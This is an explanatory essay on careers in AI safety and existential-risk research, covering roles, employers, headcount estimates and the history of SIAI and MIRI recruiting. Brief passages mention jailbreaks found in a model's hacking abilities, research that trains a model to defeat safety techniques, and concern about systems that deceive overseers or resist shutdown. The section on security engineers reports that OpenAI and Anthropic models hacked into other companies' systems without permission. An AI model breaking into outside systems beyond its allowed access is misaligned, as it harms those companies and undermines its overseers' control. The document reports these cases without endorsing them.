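# Skills, backgrounds and routes into AI safety and existential-risk research

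## What people in AI safety and existential-risk research do

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. Since about 2000, a few organisations have paid people to study such risks and try to reduce them, and much of that work is now on AI.

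Some researchers try to estimate how large a risk is. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Qureshi (2026) cites the survey in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She also names people who disagree, including Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, who calls fears of extinction "preposterous".

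AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems. Testing a model before its release is a typical task. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July 2026, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. They found universal jailbreaks for the model's hacking abilities "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the release.

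In AI safety, alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised for alignment researchers to do work such as training a model to defeat a safety technique, then measuring how well the existing defences hold up. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a Korean newspaper report of October 2026, describes the advertisement and gives the pay as $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

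AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer AI development. Much of it is close reading, such as finding gaps in draft bills, and it also includes writing the clauses that close them. In 2026, for example, two members of the US Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, released a 269-page draft bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to hire licensed outside auditors. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an article in Transformer's weekly AI briefing, notes that the draft did not seem to require companies to act on their auditors' recommendations, although a congressional aide said the version the two members introduce would.

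People who describe their work as AI safety disagree about its purpose. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition of camps. Some researchers ask only whether models behave as intended. Others worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, while some critics think talk of extinction distracts from exploited workers, bias and the power of a few corporations. Any headcount of the field depends on which of these groups it includes.

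### What fills the week

Research leads choose and direct projects. They spend their week reading results, deciding which experiments to run next and which to abandon, talking to the people who run them, and writing. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, parts of which date from about 2023, leads program less than the people they direct and need more research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

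A research contributor carries out projects that others have proposed. In empirical work, which means experiments on existing models, that is mostly programming: setting up a training run, building a test, finding out why a number looks wrong. Theoretical work is a different life. A contributor there tries to prove theorems, or to state exactly what property a safe system would have, and 80,000 Hours found fewer such jobs, most of them probably in universities. (MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers for about three months, later sorted researchers into connectors, iterators and amplifiers, a division that cuts across lead and contributor.)

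Security engineers protect a company's models from theft and, more recently, keep the models from breaking into outside computers. They decide who can access a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), look for vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, and build sealed test environments. The sealing matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models hacked into other companies' systems without permission, according to NDTV Profit.

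A policy analyst reads bills, regulations and company safety policies, writes short memos on what these documents would change, and explains technical findings to officials who may have only twenty minutes to listen. The work follows deadlines set by legislatures. An analyst of US policy needs to be in Washington much of the time, and an analyst of EU policy needs to be in Brussels.

Research managers keep other people's projects moving. They meet each researcher regularly, ask what is blocking their work, check the plan against the time left, comment on drafts, and say when a project should stop. They need to understand the research, but they don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves.

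An operations manager handles contracts, payroll, visas, budgets, the office and hiring rounds. In an organisation of five, one person may do all of this and also run events, while a company of several thousand splits the work among specialists. People in the field use the word "generalist" for someone who works in operations, programme management, research management or a similar role.

A grantmaker works for a funder. They read applications, interview applicants, phone people who know the applicants' work, write recommendations for or against funding, and check how earlier grants turned out. A grant may go to an organisation with thirty staff or pay for six months of one person's time.

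### Who employs them

Employers range from some of the world's richest companies to non-profits with two staff. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, gathered AI safety papers from 35 labs, which together give a fair picture of these employers. The companies on the list include Anthropic, Google and Meta, and OpenAI should be added to them. The non-profits include METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping a model from causing harm even if the model itself is unsafe. The list also includes university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute.

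Funders pay for much of the work of non-profits and independent researchers, though they employ few people and publish few papers themselves. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest, and Longview Philanthropy is another.

New employers keep appearing, such as Sampura Research, a non-profit that former Google researcher Rishub Jain helped to start. NDTV Profit reports that it had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, to build a "judge" that combines human and AI reviewers to catch vulnerabilities and misbehaviour in models. At that stage the organisation had little beyond its two founders and its funding, so a first job there would be very different from one at Google.

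### How many people there are

Nobody keeps a register of people working in the field, so their number has to be estimated. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 to about 400 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a later and better-documented count, estimates the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents as of September 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author looked for organisations that work on AI safety, with help from an AI search tool, visited their websites, estimated the relevant staff at each and added up the estimates. The total covers roughly 70 technical organisations and a little under 50 others.

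Readers with inside knowledge corrected the entries both up and down. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant questions. A larger problem is that the count leaves out people whose employers don't use the label "AI safety", including many academics. It also missed several Chinese groups.

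The count's company figures look especially low, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which is still more people than the count gives for these three companies. The full column, published in India by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains that the companies would not supply figures, so Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people in full-time safety work, including 119 at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this was too low but again gave no figures of their own,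 and xAI did not reply.

Replacing the 85 technical staff in the earlier count with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. But the two staff counts aren't directly comparable, because Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health.

Qureshi also suspects an undercount and estimates "a few thousand" people, but does not show how she reached that number. She may well be right, but readers can check only the 1,100 figure. It is probably a minimum, and probably increasingly out of date. LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety roles had grown 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo. However, that category includes people who build safeguards into products, and demand for staff does not show how many people are employed. All of these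 figures cover only AI and exclude people who work on pandemics or nuclear war.

### The academic route and the ways round it

The conventional route into research is a university degree, then a doctorate, then a research post, with papers published along the way. For technical work, the degree is usually in computer science, mathematics or another quantitative subject. Publishing may have to start before the doctorate. 80,000 Hours says that an applicant to one of the top 20 doctoral programmes in machine learning probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. According to the same guide, the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate.

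Jobs in the field need not be at a university. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists and philosophers who left professorships in 2026 for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute. According to Hashim, median salaries for US professors in philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. The professors who moved had conventional academic careers and changed employer late in them.

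A non-university route skips or replaces some of those steps. People who take these routes include those with no degree, those with a first degree but no doctorate, and those who taught themselves machine learning or mathematics. Others moved from another career, such as software, law or the civil service, or did their first research on a grant or a fellowship. A fellowship here is a fixed-term, usually paid placement in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor. An independent researcher does research outside any university or company, usually on a grant.

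People who enter the field by non-university routes have very different backgrounds. One could be a physicist with a doctorate who takes a three-month fellowship and then joins a non-profit, and another a self-taught programmer who left school at eighteen. The physicist's success is weak evidence of the programmer's chances. 80,000 Hours writes that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety in less than a year, but it means people from "other quantitative fields", many of whom will have had degrees. Most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for outsiders, state that applicants need neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, but these requirements don't show which applicants get in.

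### What organisations ask for, whom they hire, who turns out useful

Those are separate questions, and the evidence for them is very uneven. It is easy to find out what organisations ask for, because they want applicants to know. They publish job advertisements, write posts on what makes a good candidate, talk to career advisers and answer surveys about the staff they lack. But requirements are easy to write, and an employer can drop one when an impressive applicant doesn't meet it.

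Staff pages and LinkedIn profiles show whom organisations hired and what degrees those people hold, but outsiders have to piece much of this information together. Olson, for example, had trouble getting even a headcount from the companies. There is no public record of the people an organisation turned down.

Little has been documented about who goes on to do useful work, partly because people in the field disagree about what counts as useful. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that at least some people will probably think their work is useless, whatever they choose to do, and that some disputes are about whether a line of research makes the danger worse. Results can also take years, companies keep much of the work confidential, and it is hard to tell who did what on a paper with ten authors. Even better staff records would not show how rejected applicants would have done, so an organisation that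 hires only people with doctorates cannot tell from their success whether the doctorate mattered.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tested whether consultancies that sell machine-learning services could do technical AI safety work. Working from CVs, which the researchers call a noisy signal, they first estimated that about 1,121 of the 3.27 million employees at 403 such firms have the talent for technical machine-learning research (80% interval 252 to 3,165). They then approached 97 companies about a work trial, received 20 applications and invited eight firms to take part. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work, so some firms outside the field can do some of its tasks. But the sample was very small, the firms had volunteered, and a trial on a set piece of work doesn't show what the same people would contribute over several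 years.

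## Rationality, programming and people skills at the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, when he was 20 and had never been to college. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him whether college was overrated. Yudkowsky replied that he saw no reason to disbelieve the economists who call college mostly a positional good, meaning that a degree helps mainly by putting its holder ahead of people without one.

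The institute, which became MIRI in 2013, at first intended to build an advanced AI itself. Its research was therefore also a software project, and it looked for programmers.

### A team to write a seed AI

The program the Singularity Institute had in mind was a seed AI, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general-purpose AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence, but each version would write a better one until the program could reason as well as a person, or much better. Human programmers would write only the first version, so they would have to get the starting conditions right.

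Yudkowsky came to think that building a seed AI might not take a large organisation. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might let people build one with fewer resources than he had expected. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) sketched a theory, still a long way from a working program, in which intelligence has five levels: code, sensory modalities (such as sight), concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

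Eliezer Yudkowsky described the people he wanted in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a web page from about 2002. One reader later summarised several pages of it as a warning that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Another recalled that it left everyone else two options, donating money or competing for a limited number of places for programmers who weren't geniuses.

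The bar was high because the plan was to write a seed AI. Nobody knew how to do that, so the team would have to work out the theory as well as write the code. In a small team, one weak member could do a lot of damage. Mistakes might also be impossible to correct later, because the program would be rewriting itself. One software developer feared a buffer overflow, a common bug in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it. In a seed AI, such a bug might overwrite the goal the programmers had given it.

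By 2009, however, Yudkowsky had dropped the assumption behind all this, that the difficulty lies in programming. The change came out in an argument about Java. On the 2002 page he had written that the team would probably work in Java, a programming language popular with large companies, and several readers thought this out of place in such a grand plan. One compared it to announcing a project to build a time machine and then saying the supplies would come from Target, an American discount chain. Yudkowsky explained that he had expected a much larger program and had wanted a fast, well-tested language that was not C++. He now thought that anyone able to write an AI at all could write the code in C, an older and simpler language, "because AI is not a coding problem."

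If he was right, a brilliant programmer might have no special advantage at the hardest part of the work. The institute never built a seed AI, so nobody found out whether the team he described could have built one.

### The people it put off

The argument about Java took place in December 2009, in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a recruitment post by Anna Salamon of the institute. The post appeared on Less Wrong, a discussion site about reasoning that Yudkowsky had started that year. Salamon had written that more than one brilliant, capable person had not got in touch because they weren't sure they were good enough. One reader replied, "Well, who can blame them?" and pointed to the page about seed AI programmers, which had struck him as "only the cool kids can play with us".

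Several others agreed. One had thought the institute wanted only donors and programmers, though he applied that day anyway. Another said that almost everyone he had discussed it with outside the institute had the same misconception. A third said the page always made him think of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although he guessed that Yudkowsky meant to set the minimum somewhat lower. In a separate discussion, a reader remembered being told only to give money unless his IQ was above 9000, then admitted that the number was his own interpretation.

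Yudkowsky replied that the page applied only to people who wanted to join the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not to everyone who might work for the institute. He agreed that it needed updating. He also said that Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could, and that an applicant writing to him rather than to her would do well to mention something like the Mathematical Olympiad.

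This is a reasonable defence of the standard but a poor one of the page, because several readers had taken the page to cover everyone the institute could use. The number of capable people the institute lost this way is hard to estimate, because the complaints come from people who were still reading Less Wrong and, in some cases, still applied. Anyone who had given up in 2003 and moved on to other work was unlikely to be there to comment.

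### The two calls of 2009

By then the institute was already recruiting more widely. In the spring of 2009 it had invited people to spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, working on projects and learning from each other. Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. They also needed only one unusual skill, such as mathematics or philosophy, academic writing, marketing, software or organising large events. The institute mostly wanted older people who had already succeeded at something, but it would give special consideration to promising young people.

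Fifteen people came that summer and worked in a big house in Santa Clara. On 1 December the institute announced that it would now take Visiting Fellows all year round. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, kept the three basic requirements almost unchanged:

- a strong ability to get things done;
- a serious aspiration to rationality, which on Less Wrong meant weighing evidence fairly and changing one's mind when the evidence required it;
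- a passion for reducing existential risk.

Salamon's list of optional traits repeated most of the spring list and added management experience, extraversion, web programming, a legal background and "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical Less Wrong reader that might help someone notice what the others were missing. She didn't explain the additions. I can only speculate, but most of them look like things that a group of bookish programmers would find they lacked after living together for a summer.

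Neither list included a degree. The closest item to an academic credential was a record of successful papers, which was optional. Applicants emailed Salamon to explain why they were interested and what skills they had, with evidence for those skills. They could also attach a CV or suggest projects.

The institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but gave no other stipend. One reader said he would find it hard to take a month off work without pay. Students and people between jobs could manage this much more easily than people with rent to pay or children to support. The programme was open to people without degrees, but some people could not afford to attend.

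Salamon urged readers not to rule themselves out: "Let us be the one to say 'no'." She argued that an extra application takes a few minutes to read, while a capable person who doesn't apply is a large loss. She made the same appeal in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), where she told readers not to be intimidated and said in the same sentence that the institute contained most of the smartest people she had ever met.

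Her argument about costs holds as long as someone has time to read the applications. Nineteen people had emailed when she counted, and she apologised for not answering many of them. She found one message in her spam folder. Another applicant, who wrote on 10 January, later asked in public whether his email had arrived. The informal process spared applicants a long form, but a newcomer's chances could depend on whether one busy person saw and answered an email.

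### What the fellows did

Salamon's list of current projects ranged from research to publicity. Some fellows worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, or on anthropic inference, which concerns what people can conclude from the fact that they exist to make an observation. Others wrote papers on questions such as how quickly an AI might improve itself. The institute also wanted a better Less Wrong wiki, as well as videos and popular articles about AI risk.

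The fullest account from a participant comes from a Swedish software developer who spent five weeks of his holiday in the house in 2009. He had a computer science background and less than a year of industry experience, and had worried that he was nowhere near talented enough. He worked on the website for the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, and on The Uncertain Future, a site where visitors could enter their own probabilities for future events and see what they implied. He also worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton of the institute. In the evenings, people played games and discussed decision theory at length.

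That autumn he went back, this time mainly to find a programming job in the Bay Area, and he seemed to have found one. He planned to donate part of his salary and keep helping with the institute's projects.

Another participant had also doubted whether he could contribute. He came as a summer intern, then returned as a volunteer and spent most of his time writing, including academic papers. A third person, who joined the 2008 summer programme and visited in 2009, said conversations there still influenced his writing.

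These accounts show what the days were like, but they are weak evidence that the programme worked. Enthusiastic people wrote them underneath an advertisement for the next round, and fellows who had a bad time had less reason to contribute. The accounts describe how much the participants enjoyed and learned, but contain little about the quality of the papers. The developer advised applicants to worry less about talent than about motivation and interest, though he knew only people whom the institute had already chosen.

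### Advice for an 18-year-old

One reply to the December call came from Yorick, an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school and was about to take the GED, an American equivalent of a high-school diploma. He wrote that he could go to community college, or get a simple job and be content. He read quickly and remembered a lot, but rarely understood the mathematics. He asked what he should learn if he wanted to be useful to the institute in a few years.

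Salamon asked him to email her. In her experience, people made much better decisions about reducing existential risk when they talked them over with others. She told him not to believe her general advice, because it took no account of his strengths, but gave some anyway, in four parts, for other people reading along.

Salamon put rationality first and divided it into two abilities. The first is weighing evidence fairly when a question is confusing and emotions run high. The second is taking abstract conclusions about distant events seriously enough to act on them. She warned that the second is useful only after careful thought, and can be dangerous for somebody who reasons as badly as "95% of the population". Someone who wholeheartedly believes a bad argument may spend years making things worse.

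Salamon gave no source for the 95% and no test that would let readers who accept the warning tell which group they are in. This is a serious gap because work on existential risk provides very little feedback, so someone with a mistaken theory about the end of the world can go on believing it for decades.

Next, she told him to learn mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, since all of them teach useful habits of thought. The first three could plausibly do this because confidence doesn't fix a gap in a proof or a program that crashes. But these habits may not carry over to other subjects. Many people are careful about proofs but careless about politics, and Salamon offered no evidence that studying physics improves anyone's judgement about existential risk.

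She made a better, practical argument that programming might be the most useful choice because it also pays. Yorick had no diploma and struggled with mathematics, so a skill he could teach himself and then sell made sense even if he never worked on existential risk. The Swedish developer was doing much the same, although he had formal training.

People skills came third. Salamon suggested learning to tutor, sell, manage, make friends, build teams and start conversations with strangers. She also recommended learning the body language of social status. She mentioned the pickup community, a subculture of men who trade techniques for attracting women, as one place to learn it, and someone asked about places outside that community.

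She didn't explain why in her reply, but she had written in the call that coordinated groups accomplish more than uncoordinated ones. The institute is some evidence for this. It relied on donations and volunteers, and Yudkowsky had just said publicly that he could work with far fewer people than Salamon could, so her social skills partly determined how much help the institute could use. Employers in the field still reported shortages of people with such skills years later, but that doesn't show that an 18-year-old should learn sales before mathematics.

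Finally, Yorick should exercise and learn to keep track of details, direct his effort well within complex projects and reliably finish things. These work habits are probably the part of the advice with the clearest use in the work that fellows described, because websites and papers need someone to finish them. The Swedish developer listed both his technical skills and the focus to keep working on projects among his advantages. These habits are also the easiest part for an outsider to prove, because a stranger can check that a website works but can't verify that somebody weighs evidence fairly.

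One reader wanted more of these conversations to stay public. If Yorick had emailed Salamon instead, the reader pointed out, nobody else would have seen her four points. People too shy to write to her could learn from other people's questions and see what sort of person was applying.

### Can rationality be taught?

Salamon's first piece of advice assumes that people can become more rational by working on it. The institute had wanted to test this from the start of its recruiting drive in the spring of 2009, when one of the projects it suggested for volunteers was to design and test courses in rationality.

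In the summer of 2011 the Singularity Institute ran a Rationality Boot Camp, a ten-week residential course. The organisers wanted participants to practise mental skills instead of only reading about them. The programme included betting at sensible odds, meditation and "rejection therapy", in which people deliberately make requests that they expect others to refuse. The last exercise was based on the idea that people who see what they should do may still lack the courage to do it, which matches Salamon's distinction between reaching a conclusion and acting on it.

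In 2012 Salamon and others set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate non-profit that taught similar skills in workshops lasting a few days. CFAR later surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year afterwards. On average, they reported improvements in areas such as well-being and emotional stability.

The study had no control group, which makes the results hard to interpret. People often sign up for a self-improvement workshop when they are dissatisfied with their lives, and some would have felt better a year later without it. Others were already making changes, and the workshop was one of them. The participants also rated themselves after giving up their time and, in many cases, paying a substantial fee, which gave them a motive to believe the workshop had helped. Even if it made them happier and calmer, it didn't necessarily make them better at judging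 evidence.

There is stronger evidence that training improves a narrower skill, forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive either short training in probability or none. The trained volunteers then forecast world events roughly a tenth more accurately than the untrained ones. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by more careful people choosing the training. The researchers also scored the forecasts against what happened instead of asking people how they felt.

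At least some of what the institute called rationality can therefore be taught, and with fairly little effort. But the questions in that study had clear answers within months, while most questions about existential risk don't. Neither study measured whether training helps people choose good research problems in AI safety, which is very different from forecasting an election slightly better.

### Amateurs and unpublished work

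In the discussion of the December call, one critic asked why the institute recruited from Less Wrong, which he called a predominantly amateur talent pool, rather than from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency. If the institute's goal was to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, he argued, it needed people who had built difficult things before.

Yudkowsky replied that most existing AI projects were working on a different problem. Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, who led two of them, wanted to build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky wanted to know how to build a friendly one, meaning one whose goals would reliably be good for humanity. His first step was to find out which code to write. He said he couldn't yet write such a program, and didn't need to spend five years programming to discover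 this.

That is a good answer to anyone who thought the institute should start coding right away, but a weaker answer to the question about amateurs. If nobody knew which code to write, a record of building chips or search engines was less relevant, but it doesn't follow that enthusiastic readers of a website were more likely to find out. Experienced researchers at least had some record of solving hard problems. Money may better explain why the institute recruited amateurs, since it could not have hired many people away from Google by offering a bed, meals and a plane ticket.

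Another commenter said that the institute's lack of impressive results was irrelevant because nobody else had any results on friendly AI either. The commenter added that critics who wanted something better should suggest how to get it, for example by organising a new team. This argument also defends the institute's existence more than its recruiting.

Critics also complained that the institute had published too little. Yudkowsky put writing a book on rationality ahead of writing up his mathematics with "impressive Greek symbols" so that a journal would accept it. One commenter argued that if the institute needed one-in-a-million people, good technical papers would attract them better than a book about thinking clearly.

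Wei Dai, a programmer with an interest in decision theory, saw arguments both for and against publishing outside academic journals. He had designed a cryptographic system and published it only on a mailing list and his own website, yet Google Scholar listed more than eighty citations to it, so researchers could find good work outside the journals. But he noted that he didn't need outside funding, whereas Yudkowsky depended on donors, most of whom weren't experts in AI or decision theory and had little except status to judge by.

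Dai then made what I think is the strongest case for publication, one unrelated to status. Yudkowsky had described the ingredients of his "timeless decision theory" online, and one defender said that any competent philosopher who had read the right books could reconstruct the rest. Dai understood the theory well enough to get research ideas from it, but not well enough to look for mistakes. He argued that if it had a flaw, anyone trying to reconstruct it would get stuck, unable to tell whether the mistake was Yudkowsky's or their own, and would probably give up. Researchers should therefore publish in enough detail for readers to find any flaws, he said.

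The same problem affected the fellows. A newcomer without a degree has to be judged on their work, and outsiders can judge only work they can read in full. The institute could decide that a fellow was brilliant, but a university or another funder would give that opinion much less weight than a paper that other researchers had examined and failed to refute.

By 2011 Yudkowsky was planning to return to the decision theory of systems that modify themselves. He told an interviewer that after finishing the book he would probably need to study mathematics for at least a year first. Asked why, he answered, "A sense of inadequacy." The institute's recruiting also soon shifted towards mathematicians.

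## Mathematics as the way in, 2012 to 2017

Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute at first assumed that making an AI safe was mostly a programming problem. By January 2013, when the institute became MIRI, he thought it was mostly a mathematical one. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013), he explained that nobody had yet formalised most of the theory a safe AI would need, such as how a program should reason about itself and decide what to do. He advised people who wanted to help to study mathematics and theoretical computer science.

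### Stating the question first

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares uses a program of about a dozen lines to show why it is hard to say what an agent should do, even though the obvious answer is to take the action with the best result.

The program is a tiny universe with an agent inside it. The agent can choose action One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, medium and high outcome respectively. But its map of the universe wrongly shows Two leading to the high outcome, so it chooses Two and gets the medium one.

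Anyone who reads the code can see that the agent should have chosen Three, but it is hard to write a rule that gives the right answer for every such program. One obvious rule, picking the action that would lead to the best outcome, is unreliable because the agent is a fixed part of the program and always chooses Two. "If the agent chooses Three" therefore describes something that never happens, and in ordinary logic an if-statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. Both "if the agent chooses Three, the outcome is high" and "if the agent chooses Three, the outcome is low" are true, so a rule built on such statements could recommend anything.

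In this toy case a reader can cheat by looking up Three in the program's table of outcomes, but most programs contain no such table. Soares wrote that there was still no satisfactory theory of this kind of what-if reasoning, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A better programmer would not help, because the code already runs perfectly and what is missing is a definition.

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* presents causation as a precedent. Philosophers wondered for centuries how people learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. The example is good but hand-picked, since philosophers have also argued about free will for centuries without a theorem settling the question.

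MIRI's staff were open about how early their work was. In the discussion of Helm's list, one of his colleagues conceded that most of the open problems were still philosophy. He wrote that MIRI wanted great mathematicians anyway, because it expected to turn those problems into mathematics, sometimes by inventing new mathematics. This weakens the case for recruiting mathematicians, because if the hard step is finding the right definition, a talent for proving things helps only afterwards. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, described the ideal colleague as someone who could think about thorny philosophical problems and formalise parts of them, which is a rarer skill than either philosophy or mathematics alone.

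### The Friendly AI team and the olympiad

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had already described the team he hoped to assemble. He wanted "superhero mathematicians", probably as able as medallists in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He worried that a less committed person might take dangerous knowledge to Google or a hedge fund.

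Muehlhauser admitted that perhaps almost no one on Earth met all these conditions, so the institute would have to train people who did. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest trait to change, so the plan was to find people who already had it, teach them about AI risk and rationality, focus on the few who came to care, and give the best of them a three-month trial.

The plan did not require a degree. One reader noticed a contradiction in its wanting people who were both highly rational and deeply committed, since a highly rational person would probably be unsure that AI risk was the best cause and ready to drop it if the evidence changed. The same reader asked who would catch Yudkowsky's philosophical mistakes if he were the only philosopher on a team of mathematicians. This was probably the most serious objection anyone raised, because most of the problems were still at the philosophical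 stage.

Most of the argument, though, was about the olympiad. One critic had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in nearly finished first-round answers just before the deadline. He thought the questions had been quite easy. Two of his teammates were studying medicine "to make money", so he doubted that medals had much to do with altruism.

Paul Christiano, a research associate at the institute who had won a silver medal, gave the best defence. He argued that before people start research careers, contests produce fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign of ability. But he thought that most people of similar ability have no medal and that some medallists aren't that good. He called himself a very marginal medallist who could easily have missed out.

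One reader proposed original research as a better sign than contest results. Another replied that few young people get the chance to do it, and that people on graduate admissions committees had told him most student research was bad. When it is good, the credit may belong to the adviser who chose the problem, while a contest at least gives everyone the same questions.

Contestants don't all get the same preparation. One commenter knew two medallists from university, and both had received early tutoring and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. Another answered that many top scorers train alone, and that websites had made this easier. Contestants don't need formal qualifications, but they must be under 20 and not yet at university, which excludes anyone who discovers mathematics at 25.

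A medal is also weak evidence of research ability, because nobody has checked beforehand that a research problem has a solution. Several commenters pointed out that a teenage medallist would need perhaps five to ten more years of study. One thought the whole idea was mistaken because inventors are rarely mathematicians. He wrote that the Wright brothers had relied on a wind tunnel and that Orville had dropped out of high school. A reply cited public-key cryptography as a technology that came straight out of pure mathematics. The reply seems more relevant, since MIRI was looking for definitions and theorems at this stage. A medal was a good reason to talk to someone, but there was little reason to turn people away for not having one.

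### The course list and the research guide

Helm's list gave the ambitious reader 22 subjects, in this order:

- cognitive science, then heuristics and biases;
- functional programming, discrete mathematics, linear algebra, set theory and mathematical logic;
- algorithms, numerical analysis, computability and complexity, quantum computing, parallel computing and program verification;
- combinatorics and discrete probability, Bayesian inference, probability theory, machine learning and artificial intelligence;
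- incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory.

Artificial intelligence is eighteenth on the list. Functional programming comes early because a computer can more easily check programs written in that style for errors. Logic takes up so much of the list because an AI that rewrites itself needs some reason to trust its successor's reasoning. This is hard because Gödel proved that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Helm wanted people who might find a way around this problem.

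Helm linked to university courses, free online versions and textbooks for people studying alone. He also told readers that MIRI rarely heard from anyone who knew most of the material, and asked those who did to get in touch. One reader, who knew mainly the pure mathematics, asked about summer internships and was told yes and asked to send an email. Other readers complained that the list had no game theory, an odd omission for people who wanted to study how AIs would deal with one another.

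In November 2014 MIRI replaced the list with Soares's guide. Soares kept only the subjects a reader needed to follow MIRI's papers at the time. In the edition MIRI last revised, the basics begin with 18 chapters of a set theory textbook, four on computability and logic, and five on probability. Statistics, machine learning and AI follow, but readers can take the subjects in any order.

After the basics, a reader would choose one of six research topics, including decision theory and corrigibility, the study of how to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. According to Soares, corrigibility was so new that a paper or two was enough to catch up, which probably made it the quickest topic for an outsider to enter. He told readers to skip whatever they already knew and not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away."

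People studying privately could move on to a MIRIx group, a local group that met to work on MIRI's problems with some help from MIRI for expenses. Soares described two ways to get from there to a job at MIRI. One was to attend a MIRI workshop and get to know the researchers, although workshops were infrequent and had few places. The other was to solve an open problem and post the result on MIRI's research forum. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski both belonged to the Los Angeles group before MIRI hired them, but both were already doctoral students.

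### How long it would take without a degree

Neither Helm nor Soares estimated how long the study would take. Two of Helm's 22 subjects run for two semesters, which makes 24 courses, nine of them at graduate level. If each course takes 12 hours a week for 15 weeks, the total is about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time study and nearly six years at 15 hours a week.

Someone who stopped at school mathematics would also have to learn some calculus and then how to write proofs, which is much harder. Proof writing is difficult to learn alone because a wrong proof often looks right to the person who wrote it. Without a teacher to mark their homework, a self-taught reader has to find someone else willing to check their proofs.

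Soares's guide was much shorter. A person already comfortable with proofs could perhaps cover the basics and one topic in about six months of full-time work. Someone starting from school mathematics would probably need 18 months to two years. These are rough guesses of the time needed to understand the open problems. Solving one might take much longer, or never happen.

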